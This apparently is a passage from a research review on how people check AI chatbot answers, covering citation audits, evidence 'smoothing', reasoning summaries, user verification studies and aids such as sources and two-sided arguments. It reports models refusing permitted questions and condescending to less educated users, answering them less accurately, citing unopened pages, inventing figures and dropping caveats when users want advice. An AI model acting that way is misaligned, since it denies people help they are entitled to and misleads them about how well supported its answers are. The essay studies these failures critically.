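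Comparing the grids gives two measures. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that lead to a supporting source, ranged from 40% to 80%. The share of statements that none of the listed sources supports reached 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research mode. An answer can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if it contains a few accurate citations and many unsupported statements.

Other audits found fewer problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 94% for Claude with search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 separate claims.

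The questions, systems and definitions differ too much to average these figures meaningfully. The judges are also imperfect. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their model's verdicts with human ones on 100 cases, the correlation was only 0.62, so an extreme figure such as 97.5% deserves some doubt. But even in the best of these results, roughly one citation in sixteen is unsupported.

Such mismatches can arise because a model can generate a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a link to a page on the same subject, which it may not have opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the others, it presumably had little more than the extracts in the search results.

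An answer can also pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still mislead. Singha Roy and colleagues study what they call smoothing, in which a model combines mixed evidence into a conclusion stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. Some of the cited documents support the conclusion, but others, or other parts of the same documents, limit or contradict it.

To measure this, they extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that qualified or contradicted it. The researchers' program then grouped the evidence by topic, so that findings about the same point stood side by side, and a model scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat 3 and above as materially misleading, and 4 and above as severe. These are the results for the largest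 of their four sets of questions:

| System | No smoothing (score 1) | Material or worse (3 to 5) | Severe (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.1% | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open model) | 18.1% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 12.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 1.6% | 93.4% | 35.3% |

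An agent that has to look for objections tends to find some, so the absolute rates may be too high. The differences between systems are more informative, since all went through the same procedure. Singha Roy and colleagues think reading the cited documents in full helps reduce smoothing. Such reading cannot be the main reason for these differences, because Luna opened few pages and still had one of the lowest rates. Gemini's reports were the longest and drew on far more documents than Luna's or Sol's, so a long list of sources does not show that the conclusion reflects them.

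A reader can see which sentences have no link, and whether a link goes to a medical journal or a forum, without opening anything. They can also look for listed sources that the text never uses, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say create a false impression of validation. But they have to open a page to check whether it supports the sentence beside it, and about 15% of the pages in that audit were behind a paywall or otherwise unavailable. Smoothing is even harder to catch, because the reader may open one link, find support for part of the conclusion and stop there.

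Even a page that contains the claim may be poor evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also considers whether a source suits the user's situation, given its study design, age and population. A reader who follows a link to check an AI system's claim may also be reading a version written by another AI system. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes.

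### Reasoning that reaches the user as a summary

A chatbot's displayed reasoning seems to offer another kind of grounds for its answer, the steps that led to it. But the model's working text may not describe those steps, and the summary the user sees may leave out parts of that text.

Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers even though their working text had no coherent meaning. A sensible-looking sequence of steps therefore does not prove that the model used those steps. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models show users a readable commentary that is separate from the working text, and Palod and colleagues think the models may write it after reaching the answer.

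The second kind of loss is easier to measure, because an experimenter can supply the reasoning. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues gave nine language models complete, correct proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights. The models had to pick the steps that contributed most, summarise the proof and explain the result to a particular user, such as a school pupil or a drone pilot. The models already had the proofs, so any failure was in communicating them.

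The researchers scored each chosen step by its distance from the conclusion, as a fraction of the longest distance in the proof. The conclusion itself scores 0, and a starting fact at the far end of the longest chain scores 1. The steps people chose averaged about 0.4 and came from all parts of the proof. Most of the models chose steps close to the conclusion, where an explanation nearly repeats the answer. Human raters also found the models' explanations less faithful to the proofs, with average scores between 3.67 and 4.44, compared with 4.96 for explanations by people.

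One proof concerned a line of cells taken from glioblastoma, a brain cancer, but its later steps replaced "glioblastoma" with more general terms. A model given the full proof explained that the cells were "cancer models and immortal". When given only the starting facts, it named glioblastoma, and raters strongly preferred that version. For drone flights, the full proof usually led to the better message, because it directed attention away from raw details such as map coordinates. The right level of detail therefore varies, and a user who sees only the summary does not learn which level the model left out.

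These were small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and the models that now summarise reasoning for commercial chatbots may do better. But a more capable summariser would still have only the working text as input, so it could not restore a reason that never appeared there.

The displayed steps are still worth reading. A reader who knows some arithmetic may spot a calculation that doesn't add up or a step that contradicts the final answer, and either is a good reason to doubt the answer. Finding no mistakes is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because sound reasoning would look the same on the screen as a summary that omitted the weak step, or an account that had little to do with how the model produced the answer.

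### Fact, inference and guess in one voice

Suppose the chatbot adds three sentences about the invented heart drug: "Patients on it had fewer first events than those on placebo. It works by reducing inflammation in the arteries. Most people benefit within the first two months." The model might have taken the first sentence from the trial report, inferred the second from what similar drugs do, and generated the third because sentences like it often follow. It produces all three by the same process, which doesn't automatically label the third as a guess.

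Illingworth's title refers to a summary he asked Claude to write in April 2026 of a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked, and that if someone else had written the paper, he could not have told from the summary alone that the claim was wrong.

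Chatbots could mark the limits of their knowledge by declining to answer, but those in the *BMJ Open* audit refused only two of 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. The chatbots consistently answered confidently and with few caveats, BMJ reports, although the researchers rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. The researchers had designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary users would probably have received a smaller share of problematic answers.

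The tone matters most when an answer moves from what is known to what someone should do. In the column that the Kansas Press Association republished, Lo points out that a fluent reply can move between factual, interpretive, constructive and strategic statements with no noticeable change of tone. When he asked Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers, its AI answer first gave a limit of two hours, which looks like a fact, and then qualified it by explaining that quality and context matter more. The American Academy of Pediatrics gives no exact limit for teenagers, so the figure was an interpretation.

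Many technical answers leave out the limits of the evidence they rest on, especially when the user wants advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. Okumura presented them to four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude), either as a matter for academic scrutiny or as a request for practical help, and collected 480 responses. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the responses to the academic version warned that the data could not show causation, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the responses to the practical version. When the user wanted a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only one of 200 responses included this warning.

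The models could evidently give the warning, since they did so in the academic setting. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness suppresses it when a user seems to expect a plan. In this experiment, the people who most need the warning, those about to act, were the least likely to get it.

Models also mix observation and inference when they explain data about a person. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) scored AI explanations of personal sensor data against a checklist of ways to overreach. In three datasets, the explanations failed 29.5% to 39.4% of the items on unsupported causes and 23.2% to 26.3% of those on excessive confidence. Tighter instructions reliably reduced unsupported causes but had a less consistent effect on excessive confidence, which suggests that a model can stop making one kind of claim and still sound too sure of the rest.

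A technical answer can also hide the fact that it leaves out one side of a debate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it did not include points both for and against. The deep research version of GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions, and Microsoft's Copilot to 94.8%. The deep research systems sounded less certain than ordinary AI search, but readers cannot tell from a moderate tone that one side is missing.

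From the text alone, a reader can tell when a question about what to do gets an answer that sounds like a fact and mentions no alternative. Hedges such as "may" and "suggests" are a poor guide, because Peters and Chin-Yee found them in many of the summaries that overgeneralised. A sentence can also read the same whether the model looked up the number in it or made it up.

Asking again can recover some of what is missing. When Okumura followed the practical answers with a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships, between 71.4% and 100% of the new responses included the warning. But a lay user has to know that causation is the weak point to make that request. All six scenarios lacked adequate evidence of a cause, so the experiment cannot show whether the same request would make a model question a sound causal claim.

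## Do people check AI answers, and what do they go by?

Cited links and follow-up questions only help readers who use them. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that research on AI errors often lumps together: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification, and reliance (using the answer in a decision). A reader can have doubts and do nothing about them, or consult other sources and still rely on a wrong answer. Most people are sceptical of AI in general, but far fewer check every answer, and looking things up doesn't always make them more accurate.

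### What people say they do

In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Of these, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). People who used AI and people who didn't were about equally aware that it makes mistakes.

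The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave usable replies, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, but only 13% wrote that they always did, and 18% answered no. A quarter described comparing the result with other sources, such as websites, the links in the answer or a human expert, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Some of the checks consisted only of reading the text for relevance, tone or grammar, which would not expose a false claim in a well-written answer.

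Many checked because they knew AI makes mistakes, and some because the topic was important or an error would embarrass them at work. About 11% checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Those who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they lacked time or that they trusted the system. One respondent trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", and another had checked at first but stopped after using it for a long time.

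People learn only from the errors they notice, so good experience with an AI system is a weaker reason to stop checking its answers than it seems. Someone who rarely checks will notice few errors and may conclude there is little need to check.

Respondents also marked words they liked or disliked in sample notices like those shown beside AI answers. In one notice, "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, and "Verify the results" got four. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give clear instructions for checking instead of repeating vague warnings. However, the exercise measured which wording people liked, and a popular phrase may not lead anyone to open a second source. Some respondents wanted to know how to check, and one said that having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of using AI.

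*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Recruiting partly through the researchers' university may have raised the 38% figure. Some participants who said they verified everything also said they relied uncritically on AI summaries.

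Two larger surveys cited by Ryser and colleagues suggest that checking is less common. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and one by the consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. The surveys do not necessarily conflict, because a person who checks one answer in twenty checks "at least sometimes" but not regularly.

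### What people do

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what people did instead of relying on their own accounts. The 199 participants, four in five of whom used chatbots at least weekly, each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, working links to sources, and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

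The researchers chose questions on which the web is confusing. One was which animals, apart from primates, were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, from a later study that became more famous.

Over the experiment, 72% of participants opened at least one other page. On each question, 36% to 38% opened none. Whether people looked elsewhere depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites.

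Participants rarely opened the pages the chatbot linked. They opened an average of 1.71 ordinary web pages per question, or about 2,000 over 1,194 answers, and only 1% of these, about 20 pages, were ones the chatbot had linked. The search button offered an easy alternative, and people may open links more often when there isn't one. But if they behave similarly at home, they usually won't notice when a link doesn't support the sentence beside it.

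People relied on the chatbot even when they could search the web. With other factors held constant, the odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues think participants started from the chatbot's answer and accepted a single page that agreed with it.

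Such a page was easy to find because the researchers had taken each wrong answer from the most common misleading result in a web search. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions, but it can still mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

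The experiment may also overstate how often people check. Participants knew that the researchers were tracking them, and the search button was always in view. Most people who began the survey left when they learned about the browser extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. But the reward of only £0.10 a question may have given participants less reason to check than a patient deciding about a medicine would have. Yet in an earlier experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that people with access to AI answers consulted other sources less often than people without access, and were less accurate.

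### Fluency, conversation and warmth

Readers who don't look anything up have only the answer itself to go by. In experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not the facts were right. They also tended to trust answers with references, even invented or irrelevant ones, but lost trust when they checked the references and found them inaccurate. Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues for the point that coherent language and a confident tone lead users to overestimate a model's reliability.

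Fluency is a less useful clue to accuracy in AI answers than in human writing. People who know little about a subject often struggle to write about it smoothly, but a language model can describe a trial that never took place as smoothly as a real one.

Conversation can have a similar effect. A Penn State University news release, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

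According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you*, one version of the assistant made small talk, remembered details about the user and displayed its replies gradually, as if someone were typing. The other gave instant, impersonal replies. Participants who used the conversational version found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation makes people less critical by weakening the common assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much it would matter in practice.

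The researchers also varied what participants could do about their doubts. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the information before going on, some could choose whether to click such a button, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. About half of those who had a choice clicked.

In the optional group, the people who clicked may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't, so the difference between them does not show the button's effect. The group that had to click is better evidence, because the researchers decided who was in it. But every answer in the experiment was false and any loss of trust counted as an improvement, so the results cannot show whether the button would also help people accept correct answers.

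Yazan and colleagues included correct answers in their experiment and also tested the effect of a warm tone. Half of the participants saw neutral answers. The other half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, beginning with "Amazing question!" and ending with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. For an average participant, the estimates imply a probability of roughly 53% with the warm chatbot and 35% with the neutral one. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 for the odds ratio.

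The chatbot's warmth probably made people readier to accept any answer, without changing how well they told right from wrong. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.9, nearly the same as its effect on agreeing with a wrong one, though the effect for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers themselves conclude that warmth is a danger mainly when the chatbot is wrong.

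It also did not measurably reduce the number of questions people got right, possibly because a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong options. The added greeting and closing offer also made the warm answers longer, and some readers may have taken length for thoroughness.

Few participants seem to have noticed the influence of warmth. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 mentioned its manner, and four of those saw it as a reason for distrust.

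### Why suspicion misses the errors that matter

Participants in that experiment often mentioned intuition as a reason for checking, for instance when an answer sounded wrong. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". But an answer only seems strange to someone who has an idea of what a normal one looks like.

Suppose the chatbot had reported "HR 0.70, 95% CI 0.75 to 0.94" for the invented heart drug. A statistician would see that the estimate lies outside its own confidence interval, and so would have a reason to look for the trial. A reader who doesn't know what a confidence interval is would see three plausible decimals and have no such reason, despite needing the check more.

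A small calculation shows how much this limits checking. Let s be the share of wrong answers that make a reader suspicious enough to check, and c the share of those checks that expose the error. The reader then catches

s × c

of all the wrong answers. If an expert is suspicious of 70% of them and a lay user of 10%, and both check perfectly (c = 1), the expert catches 70% and the lay user 10%. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Better links or search tools raise c, and even a perfect tool cannot help with an answer that the reader never thought to check.

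Yazan and colleagues recorded behaviour that fits this account. Participants were no more likely to open another page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their checking depended on their habits and their trust in chatbots. The wrong answers were designed to be plausible, so people might well be better at spotting cruder mistakes. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern about relying on suspicion to prompt checking, since users can skip it when an answer's only errors are hard to detect.

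Ryser and colleagues are more favourable to intuition. They recommend it as a quick test of coherence and plausibility, especially when a user has no other way to check, but they warn that it can produce unjustified confidence. Intuition will catch an answer that contradicts itself in ordinary language. But a reader with no training is likely to judge plausibility by fluency and tone, and a false answer can be convincing in both.

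General distrust of AI does not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Knowledge about AI seems more useful. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often. They may have been better at judging what they read, but the researchers did not assign anyone to learn these terms, so some other difference between the participants could explain the result.

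By contrast, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer. Most rated their familiarity very low, at around 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, so even the "more familiar" ones may have known only a little. Someone who knows a little may recognise "Asian elephants" from a documentary and take that as confirmation of the answer, while someone who knows nothing about the subject may be wary.

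Some people check AI answers because they know little about the subject. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents skipped checking only on subjects they knew well. A participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey was more likely to verify an answer if an error would have serious consequences, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. This is a better rule than waiting for an answer to look odd, because a lay user can consider the consequences and the limits of their own knowledge without first finding an error.

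Following the rule takes time, however. Yazan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking. Nobody will look up all of those, so people have to choose the most important ones. A patient can easily see that a medicine's dose matters more than the year it was approved. It is much harder to see that a conclusion depends on the choice of endpoint, and a reader who has never heard of endpoints won't think to check it.

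### Users who may get worse answers

A lay user may also receive a less accurate answer than an expert who asks the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The researchers gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school-level science. They asked each question either after a short biography of an imaginary user or with no biography.

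On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users whose biographies described little education or showed weak English. The results for science varied more from model to model. In one test, the researchers used biographies that differed in education and country but otherwise closely resembled one another. These are the percentages of science questions that the models answered correctly:

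| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Claude 3 Opus showed the clearest sign of treating less educated people differently. Its score fell by a few points for the less educated American and by more than 26 for the less educated Iranian. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text may simply have distracted a small model.

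Refusals account for some of Claude's lower scores, because the researchers counted them as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one case it declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, because the question was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and folk music. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. Users can at least see that a refusal leaves their question unanswered, whereas a confident wrong answer gives them no sign that they still lack the right one.

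Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings contributed to the gap. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and models may learn to give such answers to people who seem uneducated. Their experiment did not test this explanation.

The biographies were also caricatures. One imaginary user introduced himself with "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", and the researchers acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results. Few people describe their background before asking a science question, but a chatbot with a memory feature can store what users have said about themselves in earlier conversations, so a model may now have this information without the user repeating it. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results don't show how current models behave.

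The more recent *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examines the wording of a request instead of the user's biography. The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models with downloadable weights, and another model rated the replies. Components of fluency, including organisation, vocabulary and grammar, were each scored from 1 to 4. One more point on a component raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

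That is a small difference for any one component, but a person with weak English may score low on several at once. The model's ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). Weak organisation and limited vocabulary in the requests carried over into the replies, but spelling mistakes did not. Zhou and colleagues tested tasks such as drafting and editing, so their results do not show that clumsy questions get more false answers about medicine or law. For writing tasks, putting a request in a clear order will probably improve the reply more than correcting its spelling.

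## Do explanations, sources and counter-arguments help readers catch errors?

Developers can add material to every answer to help readers check it, so that catching errors depends less on readers already being suspicious. Chatbots commonly supply an explanation or sources, and researchers have also tried adding counter-arguments. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, so one that sounds sensible but makes checking no easier would not help.

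### What makes an answer cheaper to check?

Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze that an AI system reports is solvable. Given only that answer, a person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding a path. This check can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

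Most explanations in the experiments they reviewed are less useful. For example, a system might label a film review as positive and highlight the sentences that most influenced the label, which praise the special effects. If the review ends by calling the film terrible, a reader who looks only at the highlights will accept a wrong label. Highlighting works well for other questions. If the system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights those words in a trusted biography, the reader can check the answer from the highlighted words alone.

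Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the pair did no better. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the pair did better. In the other three, the pair did better even though the explanation did not allow verification, but pairs also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI system's answer and its confidence score.

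It would count against Fok and Weld's argument if an explanation made answers no easier to check but still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the answer and confidence score alone did. It would also count against it if explanations that made checking easy repeatedly failed to help. Fok and Weld make one prediction that nobody had tested when they wrote. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits from a maze, they expect that drawing the shortest paths to all three will help, but that drawing only the path to the recommended exit won't, because the person still has to find the other two paths.

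A fair test has to measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, for instance by timing people. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which of the 29 explanations allowed verification, when the outcomes were already in print. One of their five favourable cases is also now in doubt. In that experiment (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), people who talked with a language model did better than people or models alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, a strategy that can beat both the person and the model without anyone judging an explanation.

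Beating both the person and the AI system is also an awkward standard for lay users. Suppose the AI system is right with probability a, and a person who recognises every wrong answer then solves the problem alone with probability h. Together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)h.

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI system is right only 10% of the time. With perfect checking, a person who would be right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and one who would be right half the time reaches 55%. A lay user may have almost no chance of answering an open technical question alone, so even perfect checking would barely raise their accuracy above the AI system's. They would still gain a lot by learning which answers not to act on. Discrimination, meaning how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, is therefore a better measure of what an aid does for lay users than the accuracy of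 their final answers.

### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge answers to hard science problems. They compared five ways of presenting an answer, with 25 participants in each group. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition: the reasoning trace (the model's full working text), a summary of the trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against it. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, and other models wrote the rest. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly.

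| What accompanied the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference between the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

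(The paper's appendix gives slightly different accuracy figures, such as 53.1% for the answer alone, which fit the two shares better.)

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than those who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as participants who saw arguments for and against, with a d′ of about 0.57 against 0.54, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the arguments for and against improved this ability, and that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The figures do not support this conclusion about traces, because a trace that merely persuaded people would have raised acceptance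 of wrong answers too.

In the paper's results, false trust was highest for the answer alone (47.3%), followed by one-sided explanations (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and arguments on both sides (40.9%). The paper nevertheless states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

The significance tests compare every other condition with the arguments for and against. Relative to those arguments, the odds of a correct verdict were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. Traces did not differ significantly from the arguments for and against on either measure. No test compares traces with the answer alone, so the tests can't confirm or rule out the claim about persuasion.

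Even the advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone is uncertain. A simpler calculation in the appendix gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy that runs from 2.6 points worse with two-sided arguments to 17.0 points better. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when they hear both sides than when they hear only one. It is too small to show whether traces inform readers, and it does not show that traces mislead them.

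The results also depended on what participants knew. On problems they said they could not solve, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with both sides, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with a trace. On problems they said they knew, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. These groups are small, but arguments against a right answer could plausibly make someone who had it right doubt it.

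In one example from the paper, the model had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, but did not identify any in the solution. Readers who can do the integral will ignore the list, but others have no way to tell whether the solution contains any of those mistakes.

Participants' sense of having understood was unreliable. They said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them see how the model had reached its answer, the highest figure for any condition, although a different model wrote those explanations after the answer had been produced. They said the same of only 56.5% of the traces. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8%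 versus 66.7%).

A confusing trace may therefore have been a useful warning, perhaps because the model's reasoning was messier when its answer was wrong. A summary would tend to remove that messiness. The leading commercial chatbots show ordinary users summaries, and participants who saw summaries did worse than those who saw full traces.

Many studies of explanations collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining an AI system's predictions, with and without an AI-written description. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, with the largest gains among people who had the least experience with such charts. Participants did not have to catch errors, so the results don't show whether the added trust was warranted.

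### Passages, links and contradictions

Readers can check some answers against a text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as best matching the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

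Irons and colleagues report accuracy and overall acceptance. If A is the share of all answers accepted, C is accuracy and e is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is

(A − C + e) / 2e.

The last two columns below come from this formula and the matching one for right answers, so they are approximate.

| Support | Seconds per correct verdict | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
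|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people missed more errors with AI explanations. Passages saved time, and people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as with the full article, as Fok and Weld would predict. AI explanations saved even more time, but this seems to be because people checked less, so faster judgments don't prove that checking became easier.

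The AI explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers. The gap between the two shares fell from about 65 points with the full article to 39 with an AI explanation, but d′ hardly changed (about 2.0 and 1.8). Participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the articles or passages, but they gave higher trust ratings to the AI system that had produced the answers.

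For simple details, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, which a reader can refute with a single sentence from the article. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. For example, the Scottish study found that leaving food out for predators reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer reported a 35% rise in breeding success. People given passages were also somewhat less accurate than people with the full article, though not significantly, perhaps because three paragraphs can omit something the reader needs.

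The study's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed a small model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although some of its explanations contained objections anyway. They told participants that a different AI system would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, which may have led participants to trust the justifications more. An explanation that weighed the evidence before reaching a verdict might help readers more.

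The experiment was kinder to all three aids in another respect, because the researchers excluded articles for which participants had mostly not opened the support. Ordinary readers often ignore it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Participants clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. These are the shares of answers they agreed with:

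| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot test, which helps explain this. One question asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The correct answer is no, because echidnas also lay eggs, but many people already believe the answer is yes.

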